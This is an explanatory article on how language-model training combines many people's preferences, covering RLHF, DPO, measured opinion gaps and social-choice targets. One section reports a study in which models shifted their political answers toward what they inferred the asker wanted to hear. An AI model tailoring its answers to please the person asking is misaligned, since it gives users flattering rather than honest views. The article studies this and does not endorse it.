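# Using measured opinion gaps to design preference aggregation for language models

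## How training combines the preferences of many people

Preference aggregation is any procedure that turns the conflicting judgements of many people into one training signal or one model behaviour. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this whenever they train a model on human ratings of its answers. Researchers have also asked these models opinion-poll questions and compared the replies with the public's. An opinion gap is the distance between a model's distribution of answers and that of a population or group, and it is often smaller for some groups than for others. If a developer learns from such a survey that its model's answers resemble the opinions of young graduates more than those of older churchgoers, it has to decide what to change.

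The survey alone cannot settle that, because people's judgements enter training at several points. After its first training on web text, a model only continues the text it is given. Developers turn it into an assistant through further stages, called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides these into three methods: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Judgements that no program can check, such as those about tone, tact or what to say on a contested question, enter mostly through training on preferences, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

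### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for this kind of training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used prompts that mostly came from customers of OpenAI's trial interface. Their models produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and one of about 40 contractors ranked them from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

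These comparisons go into a reward model, a second network that learns to give any answer a score. To get from "this answer beat that one" to a number, developers use a formula for paired contests that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer y has score r and its rival y′ has score r′, the probability that a rater picks y is

P(y over y′) = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r′))

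The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The score depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who the rater is.

Then comes the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the high scorers. Unchecked, this would push the model towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A setting called β fixes the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known formula for the ideal end point of this process, in which π₀ is the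 starting model and π the trained one:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Their contribution was to read the formula backwards. If the scores determine the trained model, the trained model also determines the scores, up to an amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt and therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly, which is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair in which a rater preferred y to y′, they minimise

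−log σ( β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β log[π(y′)/π₀(y′)] )

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, as above. Each update makes the preferred answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, though, and with it a single scale of scores for everybody.

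AI models now do some of the rating. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI model's judgement at less than a cent. Lambert also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Where an AI model does the judging, recruiting different people doesn't change the judgements, so a developer worried about an opinion gap has to examine that model and its instructions.

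### Two raters, one score

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the test question "Should a city expand its car-free streets?" Suppose two raters each choose between an answer in favour and an answer against. One always picks the answer in favour, and the other always picks the answer against.

If both supply the same number of comparisons, each answer wins half the time and the best-fitting scores are equal. With equal scores, the exponential terms in the end-point formula cancel, so the trained model gives the two answers in the same ratio as the starting model did. If the starting model argued for car-free streets nine times in ten, the trained model still does, because the tie leaves in place whatever the model absorbed earlier. Two raters with no view who tossed coins would have produced the same result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*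 (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, with one comparison per rater, an indifferent population looks just like one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences.

If the first rater supplies three comparisons for every one from the second, the answer in favour wins 75% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score ahead by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points. How often the trained model argues in favour depends on β and on how often it did so before training.

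| β | Starting model argues in favour 50% of the time | Starting model argues in favour 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.98% |

Only the top left figure in the table matches the votes. In the other cells, the same votes produce anything from a model that mostly argues against to one that almost never does. Developers treat β as a technical control on drift, but here it determines whether a quarter of the judgements show up in the model's answers at all. The calculations assume only two possible answers and training that reaches its ideal end point, which real training only approaches. DPO aims at the same end point, so the table also applies to it.

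Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a single reward to conflicting judgements as aggregation. When raters want different things, the fit amounts to an election, and under idealised conditions the scores follow an old voting rule called the Borda rule. The usual statistical interpretation instead assumes that there is one true quality, which raters report with noise. Many developers also discard the minority's votes before training by keeping only the majority's label for each pair of responses.

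Real disagreement of this kind is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Setting aside mild differences, they found raters on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Reward models favored one answer about as strongly in these disputed pairs as in pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. Reward models that predict a spread of scores better distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones. Nobody could have made this check for most pairs in InstructGPT's data, because OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money.

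Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement between raters into ten categories. The most frequent was the length of the answer, which played a part in 38% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Other categories included formatting, vague prompts and whether to refuse a request. None of the ten was political or religious opinion. Ordinary preference data may therefore contain little about the questions on which surveys find opinion gaps, and a developer who rebalances the raters may mostly be rebalancing preferences about matters such as formatting.

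### Where a measured gap could enter

A developer who wants to act on an opinion gap can change who rates, how much weight each rater gets, which candidate answers the raters see, whether each group gets its own model, which rule combines the judgements, and which written principles apply.

InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI chose them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the choice of individual raters mattered by fitting reward models to four-fifths of the raters and predicting the preferences of the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for the raters used in training to 69.6% for the others. This suggests that the models would also work for other contractors from the same pool, but the test provides no evidence about people OpenAI would not have hired. Even raters from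 the usual pools can disagree often. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts on MultiPref, where two of each judged every pair of responses. In only 27.6% of the 10,461 comparisons did both the two crowdworkers agree with each other and the two experts agree with each other.

Reweighting data the developer already has is cheaper than hiring new raters. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a minority group's preferences might count for more when text disproportionately affects that group. Reweighting requires a record of who gave each judgement, and *Whose Gold?* reports that few public datasets have both several labels per pair and a record of each rater. PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, assigns each conversation to one person, so no two people judged the same answers.

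Changing how raters' preferences are weighted cannot favor an answer that the raters never saw. Most of InstructGPT's candidate answers came from an earlier version of the same model, and the standard DPO method also samples both answers from the starting model. If all of that model's answers favor car-free streets, raters can do little more than reward the better argument for them.

A developer can also leave the dispute unsettled and fit a separate model to each group, or one model that takes the group as an input. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods, including personalised reward models and Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group using very little information about it. Ouyang and colleagues, who suggested the idea early, warned that somebody must still choose the groups and that one group's model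 may affect everyone else. If the developer does not know the groups in advance, the comparisons may not reveal them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each rater are enough under extra assumptions about how preferences vary. In both cases, it helps to ask each rater for more than a single choice between two answers.

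Developers who use Bradley-Terry training adopt a rule for combining preferences without choosing it, so the rule is easy to overlook. Changing the raters but not the rule could achieve less than developers hope. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments by Ali and colleagues in which the trained model's behaviour changed with the demographic mix of raters, but also with the treatment of disagreements, the rating scale and the optimisation method.

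Finally, people can supply principles instead of comparisons, as in constitutional AI, where the human input is a written list of high-level principles to guide the model's behaviour. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that both approaches need a method for combining what different people want, and that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, can supply it. People can disagree about which principles belong on the list and what should happen when two conflict, so someone must still decide. Ordinary RLHF also relies on written rules. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's raters and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this made the model partly follow the researchers' preferences.

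### What a model should do with disagreement

Whether an opinion gap is a fault depends on how a model should behave when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, and later survey papers use the same terms.

Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, an Overton-pluralistic model would present the arguments for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving things as they are. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large numbers of people agree with it. Someone has to draw that line, and drawing it carelessly produces false balance. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, merged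 the outputs of several community-specific models to present this range of answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to do so.

Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of residents with limited mobility. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels are risky because a model told to answer as a member of some nationality may reduce a varied population to a stereotype.

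Under distributional pluralism, the aim closest to survey research, a model should give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should split the same way when it is asked many times. An opinion gap directly measures how far a model falls short of this aim. However, matching a population is not always desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which nobody wants a model to assert in half of its replies. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the relevant population could be global users, a local community, experts or marginalised groups, and that existing distributions of opinion partly reflect inequalities, which a model that matched them would reproduce.

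Post-training seems to move models away from the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers and people's answers before and after post-training, with zero meaning a perfect match. Against Americans' survey answers, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The only exception in their tests was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. These models are old, and the comparison does not isolate preference training from the other stages. Still, a small β would have this kind of effect, as the car-free streets table shows.

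The aims can also conflict. A model that presents all three positions in every answer never splits its answers 50/30/20, and a survey that forces it to pick one position will show little about how well it covers the range of views.

A developer who has settled on an aim must still specify whose opinions count. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% favour an option, and in the second, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50%, so a developer who measured only the overall gap would find none and change nothing.

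## What an opinion gap measures

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, the best-known dataset for measuring opinion gaps. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew records its respondents' age, income, religion and politics, which let the researchers compare nine models with 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and people over 65. The models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are long out of date, but a lot of later work uses the same method and often the same formula.

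### How the score works

A survey respondent picks one answer. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so Santurkar and colleagues read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on, dropped the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They then compared this distribution with people's answers using the Wasserstein distance, W. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability one step along the answer scale counts as 1. Shifting people from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" therefore costs less than shifting them to "not at all". The score is

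match = average over questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

where N is the number of options. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0, when model and public sit at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when the two distributions are identical. The opinion gap is the shortfall from 1.

In an invented example, 40% of the public answer a question with "a great deal", 30% with "a fair amount", 20% with "not too much" and 10% with "not at all". A model reverses these shares, giving 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. For ordered answers, W is the sum of the differences between running totals. The public's running totals are 40%, 70% and 90%, and the model's are 10%, 30% and 60%. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so W is 1. Dividing W by three and subtracting the result from 1 gives a match of 0.67. Other invented models would score as follows on the same question.

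| Model's answers | W | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Public's shares in reverse | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "a great deal", the most popular answer | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "a fair amount", the middle answer | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Each answer 25% of the time | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The model that always gives the most popular answer scores no better than the one that has public opinion backwards, and a model that picks at random scores higher than both. A score of 0.8 means little by itself, so Santurkar and colleagues compare their results with the gaps between groups of people.

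### What OpinionQA found

All 60 groups matched the American public's opinions more closely than any of the nine models did. For most models, the gap was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models, which had only initial training on web text, were closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closest to liberals, people with high incomes and people with degrees. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of widowed people, people over 65 and frequent churchgoers.

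The scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, a later model trained with RLHF, suggest that this is not a move towards liberals.

| Group | Match with davinci | Match with text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

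The RLHF model matched every group in the table worse than the base model did, though the decline was smallest for liberals. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion. Part of the gap therefore comes from a loss of spread in the model's answers. Recruiting more conservative raters would not necessarily restore that spread, because a small β can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity whoever the raters are.

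The base models' better scores may also overstate how well they match public opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put questions from a US census survey to base models with the answers in random order. Averaged over the orders, the models gave every option nearly equal probability, whatever the question. In the invented example, equal probabilities scored 0.83 without any knowledge of public opinion. A flat distribution is also closest to the groups whose members disagree most, so a base model could appear to resemble a group only because that group's answers are spread out. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options shuffled and report that their results held, so this is a reason for caution about the base models' scores rather than a refutation.

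They also told models which group to answer for, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They worded the instruction in three ways and kept whichever wording worked best on each question. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but they moved about equally for every group, so the groups with a poor match at the start still had a worse one than others at the end. The closest group also varied by topic. Overall, text-davinci-003 came closest to liberals, but on religion it came closest to conservatives.

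### Other countries and newer models

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They tested one Anthropic model on GlobalOpinionQA, their dataset of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the share of each answer and ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "disagree strongly" count as equally far from "agree strongly".

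The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but could still differ widely from them. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

Naming a country in the prompt changed the model's answers, sometimes far too much. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 74% of the time when Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would respond. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model closer to speakers of those languages. However, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that changing the prompt's language significantly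 improves the match with the corresponding country.

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. By the OpinionQA formula, GPT-4o-mini scored about 95% for its match with the surveys on questions unrelated to religion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same. Both fell to about 90% on questions about religion. By the Jensen-Shannon measure, however, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well on both kinds of question, and Gemini did slightly better on religion. The evidence that these models have a special problem with Asian religious opinion therefore depends partly on which measure is used. Separate tests of stereotyping give some support for such a problem. For example, GPT-4o-mini rated negative descriptions of Sunni and Shia Muslims in India as more plausible than positive ones.

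Language models still lean toward Democrats on U.S. survey questions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most.

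### How much depends on the way of asking

Törnberg and Schimmel then placed one sentence before each of 500 partisan questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised the share only to 85–93%, and introducing the asker as a university researcher changed it almost not at all.

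Their explanation is that models respond to the bare question as though somebody on the left had asked it. When they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time with no introduction, compared with 87% for the declared progressive and 19% for the declared conservative. The wording leaves some doubt, since a model could interpret the sentence about the conservative Republican as an instruction to answer like one. Either way, a gap measured with the bare question poorly predicts the answers that a user who mentions their politics will get.

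Less meaningful changes to a question can also shift a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's number instead of its words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often shifted by more than the typical spread between the 15 countries in their comparison, which was 0.114. This is compatible with OpinionQA's results holding up under shuffling, because individual answers may change while a ranking of groups based on 1,500 questions stays the same.

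Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, repeating them with different random seeds and with 30 introductions that varied in tone and phrasing. For each model and question they computed

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across introductions) / spread between models

with the standard deviation as the measure of spread. Above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Most of the 12 models were small, but GPT-4o exceeded it on six of the ten questions.

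This ratio concerns differences between models, so it casts more doubt on rankings of models than on a lean they share. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map of world values that Nguyen and Ahmad used. The other ten all fell on the side that puts self-expression above survival, where Western countries cluster. A developer can therefore have some confidence in a broad Western lean and much less in the exact size of one model's gap. Before acting on a particular figure, it would be sensible to measure it again with reordered options, different introductions and different descriptions of who is asking.

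### What an average can hide

The OpinionQA formula can measure the error in Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps two groups' opinions. With two options, N − 1 is 1, and the distance between the model's opinions for each group and the group's actual opinions is |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6. The match is therefore a perfect 1 for the population but only 0.4 for each group.

A model can make this mistake only if the prompt specifies which group to answer for. Otherwise it has one distribution for everybody. If it splits its answers 50/50, the match is again 1 for the population and 0.7 for each group. In this example, the model matches each group less closely when the prompt names the group than when it doesn't.

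Real models show a similar but smaller effect. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models judge how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, and used the OpinionQA formula to compare their judgements with those of human raters. When the prompt named no group, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Telling instruction-tuned models to judge as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

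The reason seems to be that the models exaggerate differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but prompting the models to judge as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a prompt to judge as a woman still raised the scores by 0.039. This counts against trying to fix an opinion gap by using a model as a cheap substitute for raters missing from some group.

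Scores that treat each question separately miss another kind of error. In a real population, support for one policy often goes with opposition to another, and a model could match the level of support for each but miss this connection. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. It compares two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer for a group: describing the group in the prompt, and using a version that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by the group's members.

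The versions trained on Reddit generally matched the groups' answers to single questions better than the prompted model did. Williams and colleagues then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together across the groups, and correlated the models' pattern with the human one. A perfect copy would score 1, and random halves of the human sample scored 0.999 against each other. The Reddit versions scored 0.09 and the prompted model 0.16, so the method that did better on the usual measure did worse on this one, and neither came close to reproducing the human pattern. The test covers one small model and uses group averages, so it cannot show how opinions combine in individual people. It does show that a developer could shrink the measured gap without producing a model that represents anybody's views coherently.

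### Opinions and preferences

All these measures concern opinions, whereas raters in preference training judge how an assistant should answer. A rater's opinion on an issue may not predict which answer they prefer. For example, someone who supports the death penalty may want an assistant to argue for it, set out both sides, or avoid the subject.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the most direct evidence, a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. These findings fit poorly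 with the idea that people mainly want a model to repeat their own opinions, though the results are aggregate, so some users may still have preferred an answer that took their side.

Opinion gaps barely capture the neutral answers that users liked. One such answer, on the death penalty, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted the lack of consensus. A multiple-choice question has no option for such an answer, and OpinionQA's formula leaves out refusals. In GlobalOpinionQA, however, the Anthropic model's most likely choice on sex between unmarried adults was "Depends on the situation", and its written answer included a disclaimer that as an AI it made no moral judgements. GlobalOpinionQA's formula counts that choice as an opinion, which makes the model differ from any population that mostly has a firmer view.

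Hall acknowledges that neutrality has its own problems, since a correct statement of fact may strike readers as biased and a neutral tone can favour the status quo. The study does settle one worry about OpinionQA, that its lean might exist only in multiple-choice answers, because readers saw a lean in the same direction in ordinary prose. But readers' ratings and questionnaire results differ on which models lean most. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral, while Törnberg and Schimmel, using a popular questionnaire called the Political Compass Test, found Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 furthest to the left of the six models they tested. The two studies used different sets of models, but developers could easily reach different priorities depending on which measure they relied on.

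Asking people directly what they want from an assistant doesn't remove the difficulty, because their judgements can be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that one PRISM participant gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When the same person rated two closely similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are.

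Such inconsistency does not simply average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid the problem by screening raters for those traits.

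Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer are sound. They are concerned about value-laden questions, which are where opinion gaps appear. Some of the inconsistency may come from inattention, though they report that it persists among raters who pass attention checks. They also cite the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were close to random. The survey answers used to measure an opinion gap therefore contain some noise too. A developer who gives extra weight to a few raters from a small group will amplify any noise in their ratings along with their preferences.

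### Where a gap comes from

The raters are a likely cause of an opinion gap. In OpinionQA, OpenAI's models best matched groups that resembled InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and well educated. The models matched people over 65 badly, and almost none of the contractors were that old. Santurkar and colleagues nevertheless warn against inferring who the raters were from the gap, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial models.

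Other evidence from the same period weakens the case. AI21's model trained with human feedback stayed close to the base models. The Anthropic model's raters were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of RLHF did not strongly affect whose opinions that model resembled.

Some of the skew is already in the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with those built on Google's Gemma. The two groups differed systematically in the values they scored highly, even when the researchers controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. Changing the raters would leave that part of the skew in place, or at best work against it.

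Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 models in both base and instruction-tuned form, and their results suggest that one model's gaps can have several origins. Tuning did not create the racial gap, because the base models already matched White raters better than Black raters, by 0.089 on average. The difference was smaller in the tuned models, at 0.047, although the sizes are less certain than the direction because fewer Black raters had judged each text. Base models generally came closest to the oldest raters, while most tuned models came closest to the youngest. The harm from naming a minority group in the prompt appeared only after tuning.

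Even a clean comparison of a model before and after tuning doesn't isolate the raters' influence, because tuning also involves example answers and the developer's own rules. The effect of those rules is the hardest to assess. Anthropic's written principles encouraged its model to consider perspectives from outside the United States, yet the model's opinions were still closest to those of Americans and people in similar countries. That result doesn't show whether the principles had no effect or kept the gap from being larger.

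An opinion gap is reasonable evidence that a model's answers differ from a group's when the questions are asked in particular ways, but weak evidence about why they differ. To show that the raters caused the gap, a developer would have to train the same base model on judgements from different raters, keep everything else fixed, and measure the gap again.

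## Four targets a gap can be measured against

Suppose a survey asks the residents of a city whether it should have fewer car-free streets (L), the same number as now (M) or more (R). The letters stand for left, middle and right on the answer scale, not political parties. Opinion differs between three areas of the city.

| Area | Share of residents | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 60% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
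| Inner districts | 30% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Old town | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Whole city | 100% | 40% | 28% | 32% |

A model asked this question many times answers L 70% of the time, M 20% and R 10%. Its opinion gap can be measured simply by total-variation distance, the share of its answers that would have to change to match the target distribution. The gap is 0.1 for the suburbs, 0.6 for the inner districts and 0.7 for the old town. Like the Jensen-Shannon distance, this measure ignores the order of the answers, which Santurkar and colleagues warn can be misleading. Their formula gives gaps of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.65, so the choice of measure matters little in this case.

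The model's answers resemble those of the suburbs. The target determines how it should answer instead, and one of the targets also requires a measure of how well a model serves a group. Let a group's utility be the share of its members who would give the same answer as the model, averaged over the model's replies. A model that always answered L would have a utility of 0.6 for the suburbs and 0.1 for each of the other areas.

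| Target | L | M | R | Utility, suburbs | Utility, inner districts | Utility, old town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population matching | 40% | 28% | 32% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Median target | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Equal group voice | 27% | 23% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Worst-off target | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The worst-off target is an even lottery between L and R. No other mix does better for the worst-served group. The utilities of the suburbs and the inner districts add up to 0.7 when the model answers L or R and to 0.6 when it answers M, so they cannot both exceed 0.35 under any mix.

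The model gives L too often by every target, but the targets differ in most other ways. Population matching would roughly triple the share of R, while the median target would remove R altogether because its only answer is M. The worst-off target excludes M. The gaps of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 don't depend on which target is right.

A developer who tries to make the gaps to all three areas as small as possible must still choose how to combine them into one number. If each area is weighted by its population, the model with the smallest average gap matches the suburbs exactly. If the areas are weighted equally, it matches the inner districts exactly. One model that minimises the largest gap answers L 35% of the time, M 20% and R 45%. It is 0.35 from both the suburbs and the old town, and no model can be closer to both because those two areas are 0.7 apart.

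The researchers who built the best-known measures do not claim that models should mirror polls. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately. A closer match can be undesirable, as when a group holds racist views, or impossible, since one model cannot agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Durmus and colleagues likewise aim to measure which perspectives a model over- or under-represents, and make no definitive claims about the ideal level of representation. They average answers within each country and acknowledge that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree.

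### Matching the population

Population matching counts every resident once. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, notes that one-person-one-vote can be understood to embody the value of equality, and a model that matches the city applies the same idea to its answers. Matching also keeps minority views in the model's replies. Durmus and colleagues worry that a model which over-represents some opinions could make people's beliefs more uniform. A model that gave R in 32% of its replies would at least not have that effect on this question.

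In some uses this target is hardly controversial. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) is about models that predict how real voters would vote, so any departure from the voters' actual choices is an error. Even there, the total can be correct while the predictions for particular groups are wrong. Leaving education out of the voter profiles cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64%, but leaving out self-reported race raised the average group error by over 40%.

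An assistant is a harder case because the right population is less obvious. If the developer matched the model's users instead of the city's residents, and equal numbers of users came from each of the three areas, the result would be L 27%, M 23% and R 50%, the same distribution as for equal group voice.

People also talk to an assistant one at a time. A resident who asks once gets one answer sampled from the distribution and never sees the rest. Few people would keep consulting a human adviser who chose answers this way. Defenders can reply that a model that gave everybody the same answer would push a whole city in one direction. That is a good reason to vary answers across conversations, but it does little for the person in any one conversation.

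Nor does matching give the most residents their own answer. The average utility across residents is 0.34 under population matching and 0.40 if the model always says L. This is a general result, and it matters because the usual theoretical argument for aggregating preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out before criticising it. Suppose that the AI system and all the people it serves choose consistently under uncertainty, in the sense of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

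U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

A lottery never scores higher on a weighted sum than the best single answer in it. The best answer is L if each resident has equal weight and R if each area does. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument therefore has no reason to match a distribution, so the case for matching has to rest on fairness or diversity.

### The median answer

M is the least common answer in the city, but it can still beat both alternatives in head-to-head votes. If people who want fewer car-free streets prefer the present number to an increase, and those who want more prefer the present number to a cut, M beats L by 60% to 40% and R by 68% to 32%, which makes it the Condorcet winner. This is an example of the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. When options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite,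 no option can beat the median voter's favourite in a head-to-head vote. M is also closest to residents' own answers, at an average distance of 0.72 steps, compared with 0.92 for L and 1.08 for R. Under the same assumption about preferences, standard training on comparisons would favour M too, since it follows the Borda rule under ideal conditions.

The theorem requires more than an ordered list of answers. Some residents who want more car-free streets may prefer scrapping the network to leaving it half-finished. If more than a tenth of the city's residents think this way, M loses to L. Many survey questions, such as which of three projects a city should fund, have answers with no natural order. When a choice involves several issues, usually no option beats all the others.

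Even where the theorem holds, 72% of residents never get their own answer from the model, and the old town gets a utility of 0.1. Halpern and colleagues describe a related complaint about the Borda rule, that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. A defender of the median can say that a majority would still choose M over either alternative. That argument is persuasive when everyone has to live with the same outcome, such as the number of car-free streets in a city. It is weaker for conversations, where residents can get different answers.

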